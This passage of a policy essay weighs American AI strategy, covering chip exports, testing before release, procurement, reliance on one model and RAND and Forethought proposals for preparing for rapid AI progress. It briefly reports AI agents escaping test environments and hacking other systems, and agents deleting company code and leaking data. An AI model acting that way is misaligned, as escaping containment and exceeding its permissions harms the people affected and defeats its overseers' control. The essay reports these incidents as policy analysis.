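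Someone who trusts Washington more than Beijing, and doubts that anyone could verify an agreement, might reasonably prefer Plan B. The ranking depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. If that risk is small, Plan B's main dangers are war and the abuse of power, and the case for giving up an American lead is weaker. If it is large, a one-year lead may not allow enough time to solve the problem. Lifland and colleagues take the second view and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

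By the summer of 2026, American policy was closest to C and D, with companies in charge and the government stepping in occasionally. The June action against Anthropic moved it a little towards B. To keep Plan A possible, Marsh recommends two technical projects that the government could begin without China's consent:

- **A chip registry.** The government would record the location and owner of every powerful AI chip it could find. It could require American owners to report theirs under existing law. Intelligence agencies could look for foreign data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat.
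- **An inference-only mode for data centres.** Inference means running a model that already exists. Engineers would develop equipment that let a data centre run approved models but prevented it from training new ones. Companies could then keep serving customers during a pause, which would give them less reason to fight it.

The second idea still needs research, and a few thousand trained people would have to install and inspect the equipment. Even with the equipment in place, AI agents could use inference to think up better training methods and save them for when the pause ended. A chip registry is easier and would help under any of the plans, since the government cannot control or protect chips it does not know about.

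Marsh also wants a temporary joint committee of Congress on AGI, with a specialised staff and the power to demand confidential information from AI companies. Mowshowitz proposes something similar but quicker, that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version of METR's report. Either would give legislators evidence that the public lacks, and neither would require them to choose between the four plans first.

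Other measures help one plan at the expense of another. Sabotaging Chinese data centres, or giving the US government power to combine American companies' compute, would strengthen the United States in a race. This could push China to negotiate, but it could also convince the US government that it doesn't need to negotiate. Export controls on chips raise the same problem, and even people within the AI Futures Project disagree about them.

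## Where do the two strategies conflict?

Chip exports are the best-known case where spreading AI may interfere with preparing for a takeoff. Critics also point to staffing, release dates, dependence, revenue and slow purchasing. The evidence for these conflicts varies widely, and some would largely disappear if the government were better run.

### Staff, money and attention

The government has few people who understand advanced AI, and adoption programmes may leave them too little time to prepare for rapid AI progress. The Commerce Department is a good place to look for this problem, because it promotes, restricts and tests AI.

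The Commerce Department's promotional work is growing quickly. The department is setting up a centre to be the main national gateway for exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). Its export programme received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, and officials warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for the work, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a news agency report.

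The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took on more work in November. It has to review favoured exporters' applications faster, monitor security at data centres in Qatar, and handle licences under a new rule on remote access to chips. Unless BIS gets more reviewers, speeding up some exporters' applications will slow down others. The department has to staff both this work and CAISI, though this doesn't show that CAISI has lost anyone to export work.

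The budget gives little support to the complaint. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding and to abolish the network of factory advisers, so in this case the proposed cut fell on adoption. CAISI's current budget for testing and its other work is about 6% of what the advisers get, and a government could easily afford both.

Expertise is harder to buy, because AI companies pay specialists far more than the government does. Connecting a model to a hospital's records takes different skills from testing whether it could automate AI research, but both jobs need people who know how models fail. Senior officials' time is even scarcer. The Pentagon's deputy secretary leads the committee on AGI while also running the department. Adoption could therefore plausibly draw a small number of specialists and leaders away from preparing for rapid AI progress, but this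 is a weak argument against spending money on adoption.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release delays its benefits to everyone outside the company, but the delay is currently small. The June 2026 order asks companies for up to 30 days of access before release, and the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days after release, so a model could go from the start of testing to Pentagon use in two months. For an agency whose contracts take two years to award, a month of testing would add about 4% to the wait.

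AI companies have more reason to object, because a company delayed by a month can miss its turn as the leader. The technology researcher Alvin Wang Graylin says in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that a new model tops the benchmarks every week or two. But he thinks such leads are almost meaningless, and a delay that applied to every company would leave their order much the same.

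The conflict becomes more serious when officials act on what they find. After Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, every customer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 needed approval from BIS, according to Graylin. A hospital can plan around a known 30-day wait, but not around an unexplained restriction of unknown length.

Graylin uses China to argue that compulsory checks do little harm to adoption. He says the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked more than 700 models before release, and that this "really hasn't slowed them down that much". The example shows that a country can require approval and still spread AI widely. It is weaker evidence about how much testing for a takeoff would slow adoption, because the Chinese checks also cover political messaging, and testing for forbidden answers is probably much quicker than testing whether a model can do original research.

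A short, predictable testing period hardly conflicts with diffusion, but a long one would. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, a six-month delay in release would leave the public with models that can complete tasks only about a third as long as the companies' internal models can. The delay also wouldn't slow research inside the companies.

### Three strategies for exports

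*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, is the clearest guide to the dispute over exports. It describes three strategies. "Diffusion" here means the spread of American technology abroad, which is narrower than the diffusion strategy that Ding and others recommend. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

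| | Control | Diffusion | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the most advanced technology | A small group of close allies | Most foreign customers | Countries that accept American conditions |
| Main tools | Licences for chips, computing clusters and model weights | Export promotion, open models, few restrictions | Separate deals with each country |
| Main hope | Keep a lead and prevent theft | Win markets before China does | Gain better security or diplomatic concessions |
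| Main danger | Customers turn to China | Rivals obtain the technology | Officials misjudge what the chips are worth |

Supporters of control worry that a government hosting a data centre could steal model weights, or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. Winter-Levy mentions two precedents. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956. For people concerned about safety, another reason to support control is that each new country at the frontier makes it harder for everyone to slow down.

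Supporters of diffusion answer that restrictions create competitors. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow. Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying American chips, invested $400 million in the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. Supporters also expect the first supplier in a market to keep its customers, because changing cloud providers is expensive.

Two groups favour using access to chips as leverage. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI want to trade it for safety and security measures, such as reporting AI incidents and checking who rents large amounts of compute. Traditional diplomats might instead ask for concessions such as a promise to avoid the Chinese company Huawei. Both groups have to negotiate, which takes time. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences to supply its partner in the United Arab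 Emirates, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China used the delay as proof that America was unreliable.

### Why timelines divide people over exports

Which strategy people prefer depends largely on what they expect from AI. Suppose a ban on chip sales would set a rival back by one year but would also lead ten countries to buy Chinese systems for the next 15 years. Two people who agree on these effects could still disagree about the ban. One who expects AI to transform military power within three years might support it, because a one-year delay would cover a third of the time that matters. If the other expects the change to take 30 years, the same delay might seem too brief to justify losing so many customers.

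People's views on chip exports don't always follow from their views on takeoff. National security hawks wanted to keep military technology from rivals long before anyone talked about AGI. People who worry about takeoff may prefer leverage to control if they think foreign governments will accept good security in return for chips. American companies are also short of land, capital and electricity, which some think the Gulf can provide. Someone who expects a takeoff soon might accept data centres there to get enough compute.

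Winter-Levy predicted that a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would make control more popular. Several such demonstrations occurred in 2026, and export policy became stricter in some areas and looser in others, sometimes in the same week.

### American chip policy since 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to limit diffusion, despite its name. It would have sorted countries into tiers for licensing advanced chips and put new controls on certain model weights. In May 2025, after industry and allies protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the administration formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, including the export category for model weights. People preparing for takeoff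 have some reason to regret losing that category, since the weights of a very advanced model might be worth more to a rival than a shipment of chips.

The administration's own approach was to promote exports. Under the American AI Exports Program, which the government now calls the American SI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Commerce chose the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that only 19 companies lead the 33 groups and that selection does not bring a contract.

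Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the first companies selected, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, which gives this criticism some force. But Salesforce's package would do little to help a rival through a takeoff, because a foreign ministry that rents American software for answering letters gets no chips to train its own model.

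Chip sales to China are a harder case. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The chips passed through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. China then limited its own imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August, and that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

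Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

Graylin sees this as evidence that China has a different goal. If its leaders wanted AGI as soon as possible, he argues, they would have accepted chips about twice as good as Huawei's. He also doubts that American controls still work. He says a Chinese food delivery company used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model only a few months behind the leading American ones.

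The food delivery company's model is good evidence that China can train strong models without Nvidia. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, in which a country would also need compute to run huge numbers of AI researchers and their experiments. On Graylin's own figures, the chips waiting in Hong Kong have roughly 24 times the computing power of the cluster that trained the model. Beijing's refusal suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than a few months of faster progress. But Beijing could change its mind within weeks if it came to expect a takeoff, and the chips in Hong Kong are already close by.

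### The November rule and the Qatar deal

Controls on shipping chips to China did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. BIS restricted much of this access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

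The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is low compared with the roughly 10,000 H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips over several buildings. Operators that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

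The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts qualifying American companies, though exporters must still report those sales. A Brazilian cloud company would need a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor could install in the same city without one.

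The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on the same day that the Commerce Department announced the 33 export groups. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) promises both global adoption of American technology and protection against its misuse. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies seldom mention that someone else wrote their rules, so there may have been some disagreement within the government.

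A week later Commerce agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for American-operated data centres there, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal includes requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers. These requirements provide close to the leverage that Heim and O'Keefe recommend, but the department has published few details, and the requirements will have little effect if BIS lacks the staff to inspect the sites.

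Both the rule and the deal favour selling foreigners access to American-run machines over selling them the machines themselves. This is a sensible compromise because an American operator can cut off a customer remotely. But it doesn't remove the danger that most worries supporters of control, since Qatar could still seize the buildings.

The US cannot sell scarce chips widely and also keep them for a crisis, and no administrative reform would change that. Keeping chips in reserve conflicts mainly with the administration's goal of winning markets abroad. Selling chips to Qatar does not help a foundry in Ohio use AI, and when chips are scarce, it may make AI more expensive for the foundry. Someone who, like Ding, wants AI widely used at home could therefore support quite strict limits on chip exports.

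### Relying on a model

Once an agency has built its work around a model, turning the model off disrupts that work. An official with evidence that the model is dangerous might therefore hesitate, or ask for more proof than there is time to gather. Thousands of users would also have reason to lobby against withdrawing it. This pressure grows as a diffusion strategy succeeds.

Shared models also cause failures to happen together. If 40 agencies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given week and use unrelated systems, an average of 0.4 agencies will fail each week, and ten failing in the same week is practically impossible. If they all use one model and its flaws affect everyone together, the average is the same, but all 40 will fail in the same week about once every two years. An emergency service could not then borrow help from its neighbours, as it could if their systems were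 unrelated.

Incidents in 2026 made such failures easier to imagine. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. The incidents show that developers can fail to contain their agents, but not that adoption caused any harm, since these agents were not working for a customer. An agent inside a utility would start with passwords and permissions that the escaped agents lacked. A utility that refused to adopt AI would be only partly protected, because someone else's agent could still reach it.

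Agencies can reduce their dependence on any one company by using several models through USAi, and utilities can follow the guidance on fail-safes for industrial control systems.

Having several suppliers would not help if every leading model had the same dangerous weakness, or if governments halted the whole industry. An agency would then need staff who could do the work without AI, but it will lose them over time if the AI works well. The conflict is much milder if a pause stops companies from training new models but lets them keep running old ones, as in the inference-only data centres that Marsh describes. Hospitals and power companies could then keep using the models they had. Dependence is therefore mostly a problem of poor contracts and missing backups, except in an emergency serious enough to require switching off existing models.

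### Customers who pay for research

A company that earns more from selling AI can spend more on improving it, so programmes that bring customers to the leading companies may help fund a takeoff. People who want to slow the race would see this as a drawback of the diffusion strategy, while those who want the United States to win would see it as a benefit.

The government's own purchases do little to speed up AI research. Graylin estimates that Americans are spending more than $1 trillion a year on AI. Federal agencies had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, which is less than 1% of that, and not all of it goes to companies that build frontier models. If every agency cancelled its contracts, the leading companies would lose some income and prestige, but their research would probably continue at nearly the same speed.

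Private customers matter far more, partly because investors lend and invest in expectation of future sales. Graylin says a data centre using a gigawatt of power now costs $45 billion to $50 billion, about four times as much as two or three years ago, while the price of a given level of AI keeps falling steeply. He fears this will end in a crash. If investors lost confidence, companies would depend more on their current customers, and wide adoption would do more to keep frontier research going.

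Customers also compete with researchers for chips, so a sudden rise in demand may slow research until the company can buy more chips. Over several years, the extra revenue probably outweighs this slowdown.

The type of AI adopted also affects how much money goes to frontier companies. An office that buys 5,000 subscriptions to the newest chatbot sends them money, while a bottle factory that runs a small, freely available inspection model on its own computer does not. A government that wanted the benefits of AI without funding a takeoff could favour models like the factory's, although it would have to give up some capability. Because revenue helps fund research, promoting adoption conflicts in principle with slowing AI down, but federal adoption policy has only a small effect on that revenue.

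### An 18-month purchase

Purchasing and AI progress run on very different clocks. Federal budgeting starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year, so an official often has to describe an AI tool at least 18 months before buying it. METR found that the length of task public models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, and 18 months contain five such periods. Five doublings multiply task length by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. Starting from METR's highest recent figure of 27 hours, the trend would give:

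| Months since the official defined the need | Doublings | Length of task a leading model can complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 hours |
| 3.6 | 1 | 54 hours |
| 7.2 | 2 | 108 hours |
| 10.8 | 3 | 216 hours |
| 14.4 | 4 | 432 hours |
| 18 | 5 | 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work |

The official could ask for a tool that fixes small faults in the agency's software, but by the time it arrived, other organisations' models could be rewriting whole systems. The price, security plan and staff training might all fit a product that nobody would still choose.

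A 32-fold increase in task length does not make the tool 32 times as useful. METR's measure mostly covers software tasks and requires success only half the time. If an agency's clerks spend 20 minutes on each claim, a model that can work for five months has no obvious advantage over one that can work for a day. The agency would care much more about how often the model gets a claim wrong. The trend may also slow within the 18 months.

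A buyer whose contract allows model upgrades avoids the most obvious waste. It could sign for one model and, when work begins, use another released the week before. USAi works somewhat like this.

An agency that upgraded its model would also need a new security assessment, and its staff would have to redesign their own jobs. If the assessment took four months, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled again before the agency finished. The new model might be good enough to recommend decisions on claims, whereas the old one only summarised them. If the agency used it that way, the system could become "high-impact" and fall under the budget office's stricter rules.

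Slow government purchasing of AI harms both strategies. Agencies get less benefit from AI, and an office that monitors advanced models may have to work with old ones. Buying AI faster would help the government adopt it and would probably help it notice the start of rapid AI progress. The two goals conflict only if officials save time by skipping tests.

### Does fear of takeoff hold back adoption?

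Other critics say Washington pays too much attention to takeoff, not too little. Graylin says US policy relies on a false story in which the first country to build AGI improves it rapidly and then rules the world. He blames this story for overspending, too much emphasis on controlling compute, and restrictions that make the United States "a very unfriendly partner to the rest of the world". Like Narayanan, he expects slow real-world experiments to hold back even a superintelligence.

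Open models, whose published weights anyone can run and modify, are an important part of this argument. According to Graylin, people have made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, including some that fit on a laptop. A small manufacturer can adapt such a model to its own machines without sending its designs to anyone. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more support for American open models and recalibrating export controls, to counter the influence that China gains by giving its models away.

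Graylin's charge is only partly right about current policy. Fear of takeoff influenced Biden's chip controls, but the next administration's officials mostly dismissed the idea. They abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, licensed chips for China and, as Daniels and Dohmen note, called for open models in the AI Action Plan. The White House said it wanted to close the factory advice network because it was underperforming, a reason unrelated to AGI. There is little evidence that concern about takeoff has held back adoption at home. The evidence is stronger for adoption abroad, where American licensing has delayed data centres and annoyed governments that wanted them.

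Graylin's spending figures prove less than he suggests. He says China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year and its models score within 2% or 3% of American ones on benchmarks. But following costs less than leading, because the follower knows which methods work. Small gaps at the top of a test can also matter, since a model that scores 98% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96%. And most of the American money is private and pays for data centres that serve customers as well as researchers, so it supports adoption too.

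Graylin is more convincing about the harm strict controls would do if no takeoff comes. They would have pushed customers towards China and encouraged it to build its own chips, and the United States would have got little in return. Graylin was working in China when earlier sanctions began. He says officials there immediately offered chipmakers money and customers, and later made data centres buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers.

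Releasing an open model is a similar gamble, because the company cannot withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it. This hardly matters for the small models that most factories need, but publishing a model that could do AI research or help to make a weapon would give that ability to every government and criminal group with enough chips to run it. Graylin himself considers terrorists and hackers a bigger danger than rival states, which is a reason to be careful about publishing the most capable models. He would rather control the machines that make dangerous molecules, which is a good idea but would not stop a cyberattack.

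### Which conflicts would remain?

One way to find the conflicts of principle is to ask what a government would still have to choose between if it had enough specialists, fast purchasing and well-written contracts.

| Source of conflict | What would remain in a well-run government |
|---|---|
| Staff and money | Competition for the time of a few senior officials |
| Testing before release | Little, unless tests lasted for many months |
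| Chip exports | A choice between foreign sales and keeping a lead |
| Dependence on a model | The cost of switching off existing models in an extreme emergency |
| Revenue | Faster research, which is a problem only for those who want to slow it down |
| Slow purchasing | Almost nothing |
| Open models | A choice, for the most capable models, between wide access and the power to withdraw them |

The hardest choices are about exporting advanced chips and publishing the most capable models, which have little to do with helping a benefits office, a water company or a factory use AI well. Domestic adoption conflicts with preparing for rapid AI progress mainly when agencies have too few experts, buy slowly or fail to plan for losing access to a model. These problems are common in the federal government today, so the two goals conflict in practice even where they don't have to.

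## What should a government do if it cannot tell how fast AI will advance?

Forecasts for AI that can do most professional work range from about 2027 to 2050, but a government has to set next year's budget without knowing which is right. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology. That advice is sensible but doesn't specify what to fund now. Several proposals try to fill this gap, mostly by combining wider use of AI with preparation for rapid progress.

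### Adopting AI in order to govern it

A government that cannot use AI well may be unable to oversee companies that can. Suppose a chip exporter's AI agents produce 10,000 pages of compliance records a day. Officials who read them by hand would fall behind within a week, so they would need AI of their own to find the suspicious shipments. This is the central argument of Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. It gives three reasons to speed up federal adoption:

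- The government may need AI to test models, stop cyberattacks and supervise AI agents. It has to start early, because agencies need time to train staff and update sensitive systems.
- Companies that use AI well will gain money and political influence, and democratic institutions will have to keep up. Inside the government, an agency that got far ahead could gradually take over work from the others.
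- Agencies that adopt late will probably adopt in a rush, after a crisis or a sudden change in political priorities. By then the systems will be more dangerous, and there may be fewer suppliers to bargain with.

Forethought also sees three risks. First, people who control the government's AI systems could use them to steer decisions or obtain sensitive data, and officials who depend on a supplier may oversee it less strictly. Second, agencies could use unreliable systems where a failure would be catastrophic, such as in military units in a tense standoff with a rival. Third, other countries could see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and federal spending could encourage investment in more dangerous models.

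Some measures help with both speed and safety. Forethought recommends simpler purchasing, including security approvals that carry over between agencies, along with better data systems and regular briefings on AI progress. It also recommends more technical staff, who can both install models and check suppliers' claims about them. It prefers a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because overstretched agencies will drop burdensome rules in a crisis, when safeguards are most needed.

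The claim about rushed adoption is plausible, but Forethought supports it with reasoning rather than past cases. Waiting also has advantages, because a late adopter can copy what worked elsewhere and buy a better product. These advantages matter most for ordinary office work, where a two-year delay does little lasting harm, and less for offices that would have to respond to a takeoff. Forethought does want to prioritize those offices, including NIST, the export-control bureau and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days also suggests that a government can rush without a crisis.

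Critics who share Forethought's worries about catastrophe object that the US lacks good AI regulation because politicians are unwilling to pass it, and that competence has little to do with it. They point out that California's legislature wrote a reasonably competent AI safety bill in 2024 without help from advanced AI. They also fear that officials who rely on AI will be less willing to restrict it, and doubt that the government's own use of AI would matter once a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

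The paper's author replied that good regulation needs both competence and willingness. A law that requires testing achieves little if officials cannot tell when a company is breaking it. The author also expects a period before superintelligence when events become fast and confusing, but governments can still act and AI tools would help them.

The reply is convincing about enforcement but doesn't show that general adoption would help. An official who uses a chatbot to draft letters learns little about how to inspect a frontier laboratory. The argument is therefore much stronger for giving specialised tools to the offices that oversee AI than for buying 50,000 new chatbot subscriptions.

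Forethought also plans for cases where the government fails. If the federal government becomes too weak to respond, private auditors, foreign institutions and the AI companies themselves would have to do more. If the government adopts AI in a rush, teams of outside experts could be ready to join agencies at short notice, with tested tools and a list of mistakes to avoid. These plans cost much less than a federal computer system and can begin without the president's support.

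### Eight possible worlds

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman offer a way to test policies against different futures. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", with great strengths in some areas and limits in others? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy for rivals to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or waiting to imitate what others build?

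Two answers to each question make 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible worlds. The value of diffusion, by which they mostly mean the spread of American AI abroad, varies a great deal between them:

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Role of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Secondary to reaching and guarding the frontier |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Selective, with secure access for allies |
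| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Largely a danger, as rogue states and other groups get the technology |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Important, before China spreads cheap copies |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | High, along with adoption by American industry and the armed forces |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Moderate, with safety ahead of speed |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | A core aim of foreign policy |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | The main contest, as it was for 5G phone networks |

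A policy that is wise in one world can be harmful in another. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as anyone could enforce them and consider a new Manhattan Project. In World Seven, export controls would help less and might hurt American companies competing for customers, and publishing safe versions of important models might work better than secrecy.

They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and hedge against the worst ones. For each policy, officials should ask whether it works in several worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch the pace of progress, the speed of copying and the level of Chinese investment, and update the odds of each world.

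The hedge matters because even the most likely world can be improbable. Suppose an official thinks superintelligence is 30% likely, hard catch-up 40% likely and a racing China 50% likely. If the three are independent, World One has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Worlds Seven and Eight are the most likely, at 21% each, so an official who chose either one as the base case would have about a four in five chance of being wrong.

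The three answers are not really independent, though. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two could quickly turn into World One. American export controls also affect how hard it is to catch up.

A bigger gap for a government worried about takeoff is that the framework separates worlds by how far AI advances but not by how fast. Superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060 belong to the same world, although the later date would give a government three more decades to prepare. Anyone using the framework to plan for takeoff should add speed as a fourth question, even though that makes 16 worlds, which is too many to write a separate plan for each.

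### Three approaches from RAND

Uncertainty about AI's future is only part of the problem, because people also want different things from it. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, think the AI Action Plan lists useful steps but that Washington has paid little attention to a full national strategy. They describe six archetypal strategies, each a simplified version of one approach. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, gives their aims and some of their risks:

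- Lead the world in AI technology, although open models could erode the lead.
- Spread AI through the American economy, although job losses, hesitant officials or safety failures could slow it down.
- Become the hub of the world's AI networks, although other countries may resent the dependence.
- Make AI safe at home, although innovation may slow and other countries may ignore American rules.
- Share the benefits among Americans, although inequality and distrust could get in the way.
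- Share the benefits with the rest of the world, although the money may run out.

Spreading AI at home is the diffusion strategy of Ding and others, while preparing for a takeoff draws on both the technological leadership and safety strategies. A perfect forecast would not settle which of the six strategies to prefer, because people who expect a takeoff still disagree about whether to win it or slow it down. Mazarr and Agachi therefore end with "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whichever strategy a government later chooses.

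Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States aim to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster and with as many options left as possible, rather than try to reach AGI first or slow progress. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when a country whose missile submarines could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first in a panic. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's AI-enabled attack would have less reason to race recklessly or bomb the rival's data centres. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new military capabilities.

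Military resilience is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to guess the date of AGI. But it works only if defences can keep up with attacks. If a rival's superintelligence could find a way around any defence within days, the United States could not withstand the attack. Resilience would also do little against an American AI system that escaped its developers' control.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI agents to make what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents" more common. Perrow's idea is that in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding agents, which are fast and unpredictable, to systems that are already complex. Agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information. Jackson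 cites a Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, in which almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature way to govern them.

Jackson measures success by net benefit, meaning what remains of AI's gains after accidents, misuse and disruption. He extends Ding's image of a marathon by giving the runners buckets of stones to carry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two countries each gain 10 a year from AI, but one starts two years earlier. Accidents reduce the early country's gain by 4 a year, leaving 6, and the more careful later country's by only 1, leaving 9. Six years after the early country starts, the careful one has caught up, with 36 each, and it then pulls ahead.

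The example leaves out two things that could change the result. An early start might bring lasting advantages, such as better data or faster research. Accidents can also cross borders, so a careful country would have to protect itself from its neighbour's failures. Jackson compares these accidents to a forest fire that spreads from one untended campfire. His proposal is still probably the easiest of the RAND proposals to justify to someone who expects slow AI progress, because resilience is useful even without a takeoff. His paper deliberately concentrates on outcomes between abundance and extinction, so it is less useful for the most extreme risks.

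### How likely must rapid progress be?

People often argue about preparation as if the forecast decided everything. The cost and quality of the preparation matter just as much. In the following example, all the payoffs are invented. They stand for the total benefit to the country, and the last column shows the average result if fast progress is 20% likely:

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average at 20% |
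|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion alone | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Diffusion with cheap, effective preparation | 8 | −10 | 4.4 |
| Diffusion with costly, weak preparation | 5 | −30 | −2 |

If the probability of fast progress is *p*, diffusion alone yields an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*. Adding the cheap, effective preparation yields 8 − 18*p*. The two are equal when 32*p* = 2, so adding preparation is better if fast progress is more than 6.25% likely. The costly, weak version yields 5 − 35*p*, which is better than diffusion alone only if fast progress is more than one-third likely.

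The threshold is what preparation costs if progress is slow, divided by the sum of that cost and what preparation saves if progress is fast. This is 2 ÷ (2 + 30) for the better programme and 5 ÷ (5 + 10) for the worse one. A costly but effective programme, with payoffs of 5 if progress is slow and −10 if it is fast, would have a threshold of about 14%.

Two officials who both put the chance of fast progress at 20% could therefore reasonably disagree about a programme if only one of them thought it would work. Improving the programme could also lower the threshold from 33% to about 6%, even if the government learned nothing new about the future of AI. Nobody has good estimates of these payoffs for real policies, which is a reason to run exercises and small trials before arguing over a few percentage points in a forecast.

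The calculation assumes that preparing does not change the chance of fast progress, but some kinds of preparation might. Suppose the chance is 10% under diffusion alone, but a crash programme to win the race raises it to 20%. Diffusion alone then averages 5, while even the better programme averages only 4.4. Security and early warning have less of this problem than subsidies for a faster race.

Very large losses also make the method less reliable. If fast progress would cause a loss of 4,000 instead of 40, and preparation costing 2 would reduce that loss to 1,000, preparation would be worthwhile if the probability of fast progress were above about one in 1,500. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution against almost any disaster.

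Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, would handle such losses differently. She borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role, such as an official's duty to Americans. In her view, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a government may choose, rather than be weighed against their benefits. This avoids having to assign a value to extinction, but a government would still have to decide how much risk to allow, since nearly every policy carries some.

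### What is worth doing on any forecast?

Measures with an everyday use are the safest purchases, because the government gets something for its money even if no takeoff comes. Officials have started to look for them. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with experts to discuss warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. The proposals that best fit this description are these:

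| Measure | Use if progress is slow | Use if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists in government | Better purchases and fewer failed projects | People who can judge what a company reports |
| Backups for services that rely on AI | Smaller losses from ordinary faults | Services that survive the withdrawal of a model |
| Stronger cybersecurity | Fewer ordinary break-ins | Better protection from AI-assisted attacks and theft of models |
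| Reporting of AI incidents | Lessons for other users | Earlier notice of dangerous behaviour |
| Biological surveillance | Earlier warning of natural epidemics | Earlier warning of engineered ones |

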